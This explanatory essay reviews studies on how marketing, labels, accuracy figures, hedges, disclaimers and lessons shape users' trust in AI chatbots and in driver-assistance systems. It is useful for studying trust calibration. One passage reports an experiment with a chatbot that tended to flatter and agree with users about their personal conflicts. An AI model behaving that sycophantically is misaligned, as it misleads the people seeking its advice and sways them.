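GPT-5 scored everyone's finished work. Each step up in the model's real ability raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations (p = 0.0006). Each step up in the description, from undersold to matched to oversold, raised it by 0.14, which could be due to chance (p = 0.28). The description therefore mattered less than the model, though 162 people are too few to rule out a small effect.

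On the acronym task, oversold participants sent more and shorter messages, mostly commands, and their entries stayed closer to the model's wording. Undersold participants sent fewer, longer messages and built more on the model's suggestions. Morabito and colleagues attribute these differences to the description. The differences could also come from the models, because more of the oversold group had a weak chatbot, and people whose chatbot keeps producing bad jokes will keep telling it to try again.

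Participants' change of opinion was almost unrelated to GPT-5's score for how well they had done. The score's standardised effect was −0.01 on one measure of opinion and 0.11 on the other, where 1 would be a perfect match. The effects were larger for whether the model had met their expectations (0.47 and 0.50) and whether they had become more confident in working with it (0.47 and 0.36).

This fits the theory well, but it doesn't quite justify the paper's title. Whether a model meets expectations depends partly on how good it is, so users who rate it on that basis are partly rating the product. GPT-5's scores were also a rough measure of quality. Their correlation with human raters' scores was only 0.30, about the same as the correlation between raters, so a participant who was delighted by an acronym that GPT-5 scored low had a reason to think better of the model. Each participant rated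 their opinion, expectations and confidence in a single session, so a good mood could have raised all three.

The researchers also did not correct their p-values for the number of comparisons. The gap in perceived intelligence before use (p = 0.0009) would still be significant after a correction, but the gap in usefulness (p = 0.029) probably would not. Everyone did the acronyms last, so the larger differences on that task may be due to its open-endedness or to the time that had passed. Companies had replaced all six models with better ones by the end of 2026. The experiment covered a single session, so it can't show whether a product's description still affects users' judgement after six months of use.

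### A caring chatbot and a manipulative one

Companies also describe what their products are like, as Replika does when it sells a companion. *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (2023), by Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and colleagues, tested descriptions of a mental health chatbot's motives on 310 people. The researchers told a third of them that the chatbot cared about their well-being, a third that it had no motives, and a third that it would try to deceive them. Participants then talked to it for about half an hour and decided whether they would recommend it to a friend.

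About half of each group talked to a chatbot built on GPT-3, an LLM that was already a few years old. The others talked to a version of ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that follows simple rules. Participants then rated the chatbot from 1 to 7:

| Chatbot | Rating | Told it was caring | Told it had no motives | Told it was manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
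| GPT-3 | Gave effective mental health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| ELIZA | Trustworthy | 1.83 | 1.88 | 2.02 |
| ELIZA | Gave effective mental health advice | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.09 |

With GPT-3, a one-sentence introduction still made a difference of 1.3 points in trust after half an hour of conversation. With ELIZA it made no significant difference, since ELIZA repeated itself and often made no sense, which no description could hide. Plausibly, users quickly stop believing a description when the product is plainly bad, but it can still influence them when the product is good enough to leave them unsure.

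Reports conflict on how many people believed what they had read. Zewe's *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, an article for MIT's news service, says that 88% of the "caring" group, 79% of the "no motives" group and 44% of the "manipulative" group did. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) gives 24% for the "manipulative" group. The 24% figure is probably right, because the averages in the paper's supplement imply that only 33 people in the whole experiment thought the chatbot manipulative, which is too few for 44% of a group of 99. With either figure, more people believed the "caring" description than the "manipulative" one.

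The researchers also describe a feedback loop in which people who thought the chatbot cared wrote more warmly, the chatbot answered more warmly, and the exchange confirmed their belief. The evidence for this loop is weaker than the evidence for the ratings, because the researchers grouped people by what they came to believe, not by what they had read. Someone may have decided that the chatbot was manipulative because the conversation was going badly. The same problem inflates the differences in ratings between these groups. Trust in GPT-3 ranged from 5.17 among people who thought it cared to 2.38 among the 16 who thought it was manipulative.

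### Studies of AI that wasn't there

Pataranutaporn told ASU News in *Friend or foe?* that the placebo effect in medicine had inspired the study. A placebo is a sham treatment, such as a sugar pill, that can make patients feel better because they expect it to. Other researchers have copied the idea more closely by telling people that an AI is helping them when there is no AI.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, tested how a product's description shapes users' judgement before ChatGPT existed. They asked people to unscramble 20 words online and analysed the results of 255 participants. Some read that an AI would adjust the difficulty to their mistakes, some that it would read their stress from a webcam, and some that they would get no help. Everyone got the same puzzles.

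People who thought the system was adjusting to their mistakes expected to do better than those without help, and afterwards thought they had done better. The more elaborate webcam story had no significant effect. In a second experiment, 100 people tried both the webcam system and no system, and this time the webcam story raised their ratings of their own performance. Neither story changed how many words people solved.

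In the first experiment, doing the puzzles lowered people's ratings of their performance but did not reduce the effect of the description. The average rating fell from 4.12 out of 7 before the puzzles to 2.93 after them, and the drop was about the same in every group.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, then tried to lower expectations. In a laboratory, 64 people identified which of two letters had flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. They did this 200 times while a sham AI supposedly adjusted the pace to their stress, and 200 times with it supposedly off. Half had read that the system was reliable and had improved earlier users' performance, and the other half that it was unreliable and risky and had made earlier users worse.

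Participants estimated that they would get, or had got, about 142 of 200 letters right with the sham AI and 130 without it. They actually got about 180 (90%) right in both conditions, roughly one more with the AI. So they underestimated their own performance and overestimated how much the AI helped. They also answered seven milliseconds faster with the AI, which Kloft and colleagues count as a real placebo effect on behaviour. The effect is tiny, and practice alone made people 23 milliseconds faster between the first half of the experiment and the second.

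Kloft and colleagues conclude that negative descriptions don't lower expectations of AI, but their data are less clear. On the seven-point question about overall performance, people who read the negative description gave answers about 0.46 points lower, with a plausible range from a full point lower to slightly higher. A larger study might well have found an effect.

Their follow-up suggests that many people had not taken in the negative description. In an online study, 90 people read it, and about half had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. On a scale where 4 meant the AI would make no difference to their performance, those who passed this check gave an average rating of 4.59, compared with 5.11 for the others. They expected to get only about three more letters right with the AI, while the others expected 20 more. Much of the apparent resistance to the negative description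 was therefore due to inattention, although people who passed the check were still slightly optimistic about a system that had supposedly made people perform worse. Morabito and colleagues also made participants pass a check on the landing page, which may be why their negative descriptions worked.

The most recent study of this kind, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), was motivated by companies that sell "AI-assisted" mice whose only AI is a button that opens a chatbot. In it, 28 students clicked on targets of various sizes and distances with the same ordinary office mouse three times. It was presented once as a plain mouse, once as a mouse with "predictive AI" and once as a mouse with AI that supposedly read signals from a sensor on the left hand. The researchers staged a small fault while connecting to the AI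 to make the story convincing.

The students expected to do better with either kind of AI. Afterwards, they rated how well they had done, how demanding the task was and how easy the mouse was to use. Neither these ratings nor their speed and accuracy differed between the labels, but with 28 students, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

A description can also make people underrate a product without criticising it. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, offered 365 people a choice between a large model and a small one that uses less energy. Telling people about the energy use multiplied their odds of choosing the small model by more than 12. Those who chose the small model were less satisfied and thought its quality lower than those who chose the large one, though both groups used their models in much the same way. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo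 effect of the "eco-friendly" label, but the two groups may have differed from the start because participants chose their own model.

### When use corrects the description

As expectation-disconfirmation theory predicts, people in these experiments who got more than they expected raised their opinion of the product, and people who got less lowered it. The results gave less support to the theory's prediction that the original description stops mattering, although none of the studies lasted long enough to test it fairly.

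The theory also leaves open whether overselling pays. Suppose, as many versions of it do, that the original expectation counts in its own right as well as through disappointment:

final rating = *a* × expectation + *b* × (performance − expectation)

A company gains by overselling if *a* is larger than *b*, because the description then raises users' opinions more than disappointment lowers them, but overselling backfires if *b* is larger. Most of the evidence here suggests that *a* is larger. The paper on the landing-page experiment reports that oversold users kept the higher opinion, and the "caring" chatbot kept its lead after half an hour. *From Expectation to Evaluation* (Sun, Dillion and colleagues, 2026) also found in two experiments that people gave better ratings to suggestions of equal quality when they expected more.

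A video game study that Kosch and colleagues describe is a counterexample. Players who had seen good ratings for a game liked it more if it lived up to them, but judged an unenjoyable game more harshly than they would have without the ratings. That suggests the effect of a description depends on how obvious the failure is. A mouse click either hits the target or misses, and ELIZA's replies are plainly nonsense, so the description soon stops mattering. People have no such check on whether a chatbot's advice was good, or whether they would have solved fewer puzzles without help.

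Many claims about AI are hard for users to check. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, people who used chatbots for small tasks did not discover that this saved them almost no time, because they never saw how long the same task took without a chatbot. A driver on a test drive may never encounter the situation in which the car's software fails.

A lasting belief doesn't always change what people do. The video that presented LLMs as companions led people to attribute more of a mind to them, but not to rely on them more. But Aalto University's *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk-taking* describes a placebo study in which people with high expectations of a sham technology made riskier decisions.

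### Leaderboards that run on users' preferences

AI companies often advertise their leaderboard rankings, and some leaderboards rank models by users' votes. The best known of these is Chatbot Arena, where a user gives the same prompt to two models and votes for the answer they prefer. Morabito and colleagues argue that such preference data measure how well a company managed users' expectations at least as much as the quality of the model.

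These experiments did not collect leaderboard votes, and the criticism applies less to Chatbot Arena than to other ratings. In the Arena's original format, users don't learn the models' names until they have voted, so a company's reputation can help only if users recognise its model from the way it writes. General enthusiasm for AI should help both answers equally. The criticism applies in full where people know which product they are rating, as in app-store reviews, satisfaction surveys and Microsoft's survey of how productive Copilot users felt. A well-advertised chatbot could score higher there than an equally good rival.

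Leaderboards also create expectations. The reasoning and creativity scores on the landing pages came from the models' positions on the Arena's own rankings, so the experiment partly tested how seeing a ranking affects users. If a high rank raises a product's later ratings when users know its name, a product that leads early may be hard to overtake.

Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the names, or else asking users beforehand what they expect and adjusting for their answers in the analysis. Hiding the names is safer, because a short question about expectations will miss part of what people believe. A leaderboard operator could also measure the names' effect directly by showing them to a random half of voters and comparing the two groups' rankings.

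LLM judges are cheaper than human users, but a product's description can sway their ratings too. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, LLMs gave better ratings to suggestions of equal quality when a statement had raised expectations. *Label Effects* (2026) reports that both people and LLMs rely heavily on source labels when deciding whether to trust a text. Names therefore need to be hidden from LLM judges too.

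## Experiments on telling users how reliable an AI is

People who can't easily check a product tend to keep believing what they read about it beforehand. Researchers have tried to correct such beliefs about AI by telling users how reliable it is, through accuracy figures, hedges in the answers, permanent disclaimers and short lessons. Many of these methods lower trust, but that helps only if people lose trust mainly in the wrong answers.

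### How well people judge a chatbot's answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with an LLM's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers also recorded the model's confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see.

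They scored people's estimates and the model's confidence in the same two ways. To find the calibration error, they grouped answers by confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right, and averaged the differences:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |average confidence − share right|

A perfect score is 0. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives a discrimination of 0.5, and perfect judgment gives 1.

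A user can be well calibrated but bad at discriminating between right and wrong answers, or the reverse. If a chatbot is right 60% of the time, a user who gives every answer a 60% chance of being right has no calibration error but doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A user who gives every right answer 95% and every wrong answer 90% discriminates perfectly but is badly overconfident. In UC Irvine's announcement (2025), Steyvers calls people's shortfalls on the two measures the calibration gap and the discrimination gap.

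In the first experiment, 122 people saw the LLMs' original explanations. In the second, 179 people saw explanations in which the LLM wrote that it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", regardless of its actual confidence. The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the LLM's confidence, to estimate what would happen if the wording always matched.

| Measure and LLM | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, matched wording |
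|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| Discrimination, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| Discrimination, GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the exam questions, they also overestimated the LLMs' accuracy. On the trivia questions, their calibration error was almost as low as the model's, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than on the exam questions. Measuring only calibration would have missed this weakness.

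Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their discrimination score, which measures this ability, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of how sure the LLM was.

The gain from matched wording is an estimate, because nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to get the best scores from the same data, which makes the gain look larger. But averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.203 and the discrimination score 0.649, both still better than with ordinary explanations.

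Matched wording did not lead people to answer more exam questions correctly. They gave the LLM's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the LLM was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only people who can look it up, ask an expert or put off the decision.

### When a fall in trust helps

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, 70 of them correctly, and a user accepts 87 of the answers. With either of two different warnings, the user accepts 67. These numbers are all invented.

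| | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | All answers accepted | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 63 | 24 | 87 | 69 |
| Blanket warning | 49 | 18 | 67 | 61 |
| Selective warning | 61 | 6 | 67 | 85 |

A good decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. Both warnings bring the number of accepted answers close to 70, the number that are right, so a researcher who measured only overall reliance would call both a success. But the blanket warning leads to worse decisions than no warning, because the user rejects 14 more right answers and only six more wrong ones. With the selective warning, the user rejects two more right answers and 18 more wrong ones.

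The blanket warning lowers acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same 20 percentage points. Such a warning always reduces the number of good decisions if the AI is right more than half the time. It may still be worth having where errors are serious, since one wrong dose of medicine can do more harm than ignoring several pieces of good advice.

Researchers often make the AI wrong on half the questions, so that people gain nothing by accepting every answer. People in these experiments also lose nothing by rejecting every answer, so a warning that causes blanket distrust can look harmless there but do harm with a chatbot that is usually right.

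### Accuracy figures

Giving people an accuracy figure can raise their trust even when the figure is poor. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports an experiment in which people tried to spot deception with help from a machine. They trusted its predictions more when they saw an accuracy figure, even one of only 50%, than when they saw none. Lowering the stated accuracy from 87% to 50% reduced their trust only a little.

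In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested 175 students to compare two ways of wording the same accuracy figure. The students imagined they were clinicians and sorted images of tissue samples into healthy and diseased, with advice from a simulated non-LLM AI that was wrong on 10 of 60 images, all of the same type. Beforehand, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third saw no figure. Vicente and Matute chose 80% partly because earlier research, including a 2019 study by Yin and colleagues, suggested that people regard a model above that level as reliable.

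In the second half of the assisted task, students who had read "20% wrong" made fewer mistakes on the misleading images than students who had seen no figure. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy. Their data don't support this, because the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.997). The main measure also covered only images on which the AI was wrong, so it can't show whether the students also ignored good advice.

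The figures made the students' beliefs about the AI less accurate. The AI was wrong 16.7% of the time. Students who saw no figure estimated that it was wrong 22.3% of the time, those who read "20% wrong" estimated 27.3%, and those who read "80% correct" estimated 35.0%. Like the experts in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiment, the students may have overcorrected.

A chatbot could instead give a confidence figure for each answer. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) tested this by showing some people an LLM's answer and others the answer with the LLM's stated confidence. Seeing the answer made people between 5.6 and 7 percentage points more accurate, and adding the confidence figure did not improve accuracy significantly further. But people's confidence rose by more than their accuracy in both cases, so their overconfidence grew by 4.2 points with the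 answer alone and by 7.6 points with the confidence figure added. Confidence figures from an overconfident model can therefore make users more overconfident too.

An accuracy figure applies only to the kind of material it was measured on, as with Workado's detector. A chatbot that does well on exam questions may do badly on legal citations. A fair accuracy label would need to list results for several tasks, much as a drug facts box lists a medicine's benefits and side effects.

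### Hedges inside the answer

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had 404 people answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a made-up AI search engine, four of them right and four wrong. In two groups, half the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The table shows the share of people's final answers that were correct.

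| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Both hedges raised accuracy more when the AI was wrong than they lowered it when the AI was right, but whether they help overall depends on how often the AI is right. The first-person hedge lowered accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong, so it improves accuracy overall only if the answer has less than about a 74% chance of being right. For the impersonal hedge, the threshold is about 57%. These figures are rough because they come from an exploratory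 analysis of a few questions.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges seem to have helped by prompting people to check. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. A real chatbot could do better by hedging mainly on answers it is likely to get wrong. Even with the first-person hedges, people did no better overall (72.8% correct) than those with no AI (74.2%), but the AI was wrong half the time, so they had little to gain from it.

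Highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer may be worse than hedging the whole answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of marking uncertainty. People who saw uncertainty marked word by word agreed with the AI more often but were no better at spotting its errors. When the marks applied to whole relations stated in the answer, people clicked fewer links and searched the web less, apparently because they relied on the marks instead of checking.

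Links to sources may be a better kind of signal, because users can follow them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested explanations and sources on questions the researchers chose for their difficulty. Without either, people agreed with 78.2% of the LLM's wrong answers and only 67.2% of its right ones. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), which summarises that experiment, explanations tended to increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike, while sources that people could check reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones.

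### Standing disclaimers

Many chatbots display a line such as "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the screen. The University of Wisconsin–Madison survey found that most Americans already know this. A disclaimer that repeats it doesn't help them tell which answers are wrong.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fuller warnings work better than the usual one-line disclaimer. Of its 500 US participants, 116 saw only the disclaimer. The others read a series of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example of a bad answer to a health question. Everyone then looked at the same five ChatGPT conversations about health questions.

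People who read the cards trusted LLMs less for health information (2.73 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.13 without them). Trust fell further when the cards dealt specifically with health risks. But the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use an LLM (3.85, compared with 3.97 without them). The researchers didn't test whether people could tell good answers from bad ones, so the cards could have lowered trust in all answers or mainly in bad ones. The experiment also had no group without a disclaimer, so it can't show whether the usual disclaimer has any effect.

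The cards made LLMs less popular relative to ordinary web search for medical questions and for advice on living with an impairment, but people still preferred LLMs for emotional companionship. They were not necessarily cautious about the right uses, since a lonely person who relies on a chatbot may also come to harm.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real problem they had with someone in their lives. The chatbot tended to flatter and agree with them. A banner that said only that it was an AI made no measurable difference to how people saw it. Banners that warned of the flattery led people to rate the chatbot as less objective and its answers as lower in quality, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them and did not make them feel any less understood.

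People may also overestimate how much disclaimers affect them. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants rated paragraphs of advice that came with various disclaimers. They generally trusted the paragraphs whatever the disclaimer, with trust averaging 3.94 out of 5, but they rated the disclaimers' influence on them at an average of 3.25 out of 5.

Some evidence suggests that warnings can work. *PaperTrail* cites an experiment in which a simple, persistent disclaimer was effective. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, cite the same line of work, in which reminders to verify the AI's information made people less likely both to accept wrong advice and to reject right advice. Unlike the disclaimer "AI can make mistakes", these reminders give people something to do.

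### Short lessons

Puppart and Aru tested a lesson on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Some read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well, which took them 4.3 minutes on average. The others read only a general introduction. All then solved eight maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

In Puppart and Aru's experiment with 36 students, those who had read the full text accepted 48.7% of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations, compared with 55.9% for those who had read only the introduction, a difference that could easily be chance. They also rejected 36.8% of the right recommendations, compared with 19.1%, which was a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Overall, they made the right decision about ChatGPT's advice 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the other group. These results fit blanket distrust,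 though the sample is too small for a firm conclusion. Puppart and Aru also cite a 2023 experiment in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake.

Other lessons have made people more cautious only in some situations. In an experiment on health questions, researchers gave about 400 people a brief explanation of ChatGPT as an animation or a set of images. These people were less willing to use it in higher-risk situations than a control group (2.42 out of 5 after the animation and 2.69 after the images, compared with 3.12), but equally willing in lower-risk ones. The researchers measured intentions, not behaviour. ChatGPT also answers some risky questions well, so some people may have ruled out good advice.

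*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested a brief workshop for middle-school pupils, who then used an LLM on science problems. Pupils who had taken the workshop were less likely to accept vague prompts than those who had not, and they asked more follow-up questions when a prompt left out something the LLM needed. But they were not reliably better at telling vague prompts from clear ones, so part of the change was general caution. They did modestly better on the final task, though scores were low in both groups.

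Researchers also need a control group to show that a lesson caused a fall in trust. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of an LLM going through training, and a control group of 133 did not. The role-players rated their knowledge of AI higher afterwards. Their trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70, but the control group's fell almost as much, from 4.91 to 4.54, perhaps because both groups had heard about AI's limitations.

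### Which remedies can reach the public

Advertisers, journalists and teachers can pass on accuracy figures, general warnings and lessons even to people who have never used a chatbot. People can learn from these which tasks suit an AI, or that one chatbot guesses far more than another. They can't learn whether a particular answer is right, so within a single task such messages can do little more than raise or lower trust in all the AI's answers.

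Hedges, confidence figures and links to sources can vary from answer to answer, but only the company that runs the chatbot can build them in, and it has to detect when an answer is doubtful. Steyvers and colleagues had to run the LLM twice, first to get an answer and how confident it was, then to write an explanation that matched that level of confidence.

Companies may also have a commercial reason to choose the less useful hedge. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people were less inclined to use the AI when it hedged in the first person (2.91 out of 5) than when it never hedged (3.25). People who saw the impersonal hedge were no less inclined to use it (3.36). They got fewer answers right than those who saw the first-person hedge (67.9% compared with 72.8%), but that difference could be due to chance.

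## Driver-assistance marketing and what drivers believed

Partial automation in cars is an older product, and researchers have measured its marketing, its buyers' beliefs and their behaviour. The car steers, accelerates and brakes under certain conditions, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Engineers call this Level 2 on a scale that runs to Level 5, and only cars at Level 3 or above count as driving themselves. Tesla sold its Level 2 system as Autopilot, Cadillac as Super Cruise and Nissan as ProPILOT Assist.

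### What drivers read into a name

In an October 2018 survey by the motoring organisation AAA, 40% of the Americans questioned expected driver-assistance systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves (*What's In A Name*, 2018). AAA also tested four cars with such systems. On a closed track, all four kept their lane and reacted to a tow truck ahead. But when the car in front changed lanes to reveal a stationary one, three of the four would have crashed if the driver hadn't intervened. Nearly 90% of driver interventions were needed because the car could not hold its position in the lane.

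The 40% who told AAA that a car with one of these systems can "drive by itself" were wrong, but perhaps less so than it seems, since some may have meant a few minutes on an open freeway, where AAA found that the systems worked best. AAA also asked about the systems' names as a group, so its survey can't show whether a plainer name would have led people to expect less.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, compared the names directly. *What's in a name* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 2,005 US drivers, each asked about two of five systems, chosen at random. They heard only the names, with no brand or description. The table shows the percentage who thought each behaviour was safe while the system was on, using figures from Teoh's 2019 slides, *Driving Automation Research Program*.

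| Behaviour | Autopilot | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Driving Assistant Plus | Traffic Jam Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands off the wheel | 48 | 27 | 33 | 27 | 21 |
| Looking at scenery | 36 | 29 | 32 | 31 | 25 |
| Talking on a mobile phone | 34 | 26 | 26 | 27 | 22 |
| Texting | 16 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Taking a nap | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Teoh assigned the names at random, so the names must have caused most of these differences. The gap is widest for taking one's hands off the wheel, where the names led people to rank the systems in the wrong order. Super Cruise was the only one of the five that let drivers take their hands off, because it checks their attention with a camera. Tesla's manual called Autopilot's steering a "hands-on feature", as IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) points out. Many people overestimated Autopilot, and most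 of those asked about Super Cruise underestimated it.

The survey measured what drivers guessed from a system's name alone. Few of them had used such a system, and buyers learn more about a car than its name, so owners may believe something different after a month.

### One car with two sales messages

Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, tested a whole sales message and then watched people drive. The study was for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity that AAA set up. The 90 participants had never driven a car with partial automation, and all of them drove the same 2018 Cadillac, with its logos covered and Super Cruise renamed. Half were told the system was called AutonoDrive and half were told it was called DriveAssist. Within each half, a third read a booklet, a third watched a video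 and a third went on a demonstration drive with a researcher.

The DriveAssist materials stressed the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, while the AutonoDrive materials stressed its abilities and how much work it saved. The AutonoDrive booklet promised that drivers would feel "like you're riding on rails" and showed a smiling driver with her hands behind her head. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video read the limitations quickly and in a flat voice. On the AutonoDrive demonstration drives, the researcher dramatically lifted his hands off the wheel and personally vouched for the system.

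Singer and Jenness write that both versions included all the important safety information and contained nothing false. The second claim is doubtful, because the AutonoDrive materials called the system "self-driving", which no Level 2 system is. But both versions told people that the driver must stay alert, and afterwards 88 of the 90 participants picked the correct description of the driver's role.

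The two groups still disagreed about what the car could do. Participants judged whether the system would act to avoid each of eight possible collisions without the driver's help. The table shows the percentage who thought it probably or definitely would, before and after they drove 31 miles of freeway with the system.

| Situation | DriveAssist, before | AutonoDrive, before | DriveAssist, after | AutonoDrive, after |
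|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car alongside starts moving into your lane | 4 | 42 | 18 | 49 |
| Slower vehicle cuts in, leaving a very small gap | 40 | 67 | 71 | 82 |
| Car in front brakes hard | 64 | 84 | 80 | 96 |
| Slower motorcycle ahead | 53 | 82 | 76 | 80 |
| Stopped traffic ahead | 67 | 91 | 76 | 98 |
| Construction worker standing in your lane | 16 | 27 | 20 | 29 |
| Mattress lying in your lane | 14 | 22 | 23 | 36 |
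| Deer walking towards your lane | 7 | 13 | 11 | 11 |

Before the drive, the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident in all eight situations. It was also significantly more confident in seven of 18 others, which were about whether the system could hold its lane and speed, for example on a steep hill or at a toll booth. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which make a significant result easier to get, but 15 significant results out of 26 is far more than chance would produce.

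AutonoDrive drivers were also more willing to take risks. Before driving, 65% of them said they would be more willing to eat at the wheel with the system on than without it, compared with 27% of DriveAssist drivers. For talking on a handheld phone, the figures were 45% and 13%.

### Did driving the car correct these beliefs?

Expectation-disconfirmation theory predicts that experience will pull both groups towards the truth. Averaged over the eight situations, the gap between the groups did shrink, from 20 points to 13, and only three of the eight differences were still significant. But the AutonoDrive group's average rose from 54% to 60% instead of falling, while the DriveAssist group's rose from 33% to 47%.

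Some of this was learning, since the system does slow down for traffic ahead, but much of it wasn't. Both groups' training materials made clear that the system can't detect vehicles at its sides. Yet 56% of the AutonoDrive group believed that it could, both before and after the drive, while the share of the DriveAssist group who believed this rose from 11% to 16%. (The paper's tables seem to have swapped the columns for "sides" and "behind", so these figures follow its text and test statistics.) After the drive, 62% of DriveAssist drivers thought the car would slow down for a tight curve, up from 27% before it. Singer and Jenness count that belief as wrong and potentially dangerous.

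The gap between the groups grew on a few questions. Before the drive, the groups were about equally confident that the system could cope at night without street lights (27% for AutonoDrive and 30% for DriveAssist). Afterwards the figures were 51% and 33%, although everyone had driven in dry daylight. The AutonoDrive group seems to have generalised from a pleasant half-hour drive to conditions in which it had not tried the system.

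Singer and Jenness describe an earlier study by Beggiato and Krems that had the opposite result. In a driving simulator, 51 people used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, on three trips over six weeks. Some had read an accurate description of the system, some had read one that left out its problems, and others had read one that included invented problems. Their beliefs converged on the truth, and those whose description had left out the problems ended up trusting the system least.

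Singer and Jenness suggest that the drivers in their study rarely met a situation that could have proved them wrong. A follow-up study by Beggiato and colleagues supports this. Its 15 participants drove the same road ten times and tended to forget limitations they had learned about in training but never experienced.

### Hands, feet and slow reactions

The sales message also affected behaviour. AutonoDrive drivers had both hands off the wheel 88% of the time, compared with 77% for DriveAssist drivers, and their feet off the pedals 70% of the time, compared with 54%. Super Cruise allows both, so the difference is a sign of confidence rather than evidence of misuse.

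At the far end of the route, the system reached the edge of its map and handed control back to the driver with a beep and a flashing red light on the steering wheel, but no advance notice. Among AutonoDrive drivers, 23% took more than five seconds to grasp the wheel, compared with 6% of DriveAssist drivers. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's fact sheet, *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), lists slow reactions among its key findings but leaves out the significance test. The full paper compared reactions above and below four seconds and found no significant effect of the sales message (p = 0.22).

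That comparison included only 76 people, so the gap between 23% and 6% amounts to six or seven drivers. The researcher in the passenger seat also told drivers to take the wheel if they were slow to do so, and some may have been waiting for that instruction. The result is suggestive and should be tested in a larger study.

The experiment can't show how much the name alone mattered, because the wording, the pictures and the researcher's manner changed with it. After the drive, 42% of the AutonoDrive group thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. Singer and Jenness think this may mean that a misleading name can influence even people who recognize that it's misleading. But the 42% may have been the people it hadn't influenced.

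### Teaching drivers the limits

In 2018, AAA advised drivers to read the manual and ask the dealer for a demonstration. In the 2020 experiment, people who had a demonstration found it more useful for learning to switch the system on than people who watched the video found the video. But they were the least likely to take the wheel within four seconds (p = 0.043). They may have trusted the system more because they had already watched it work.

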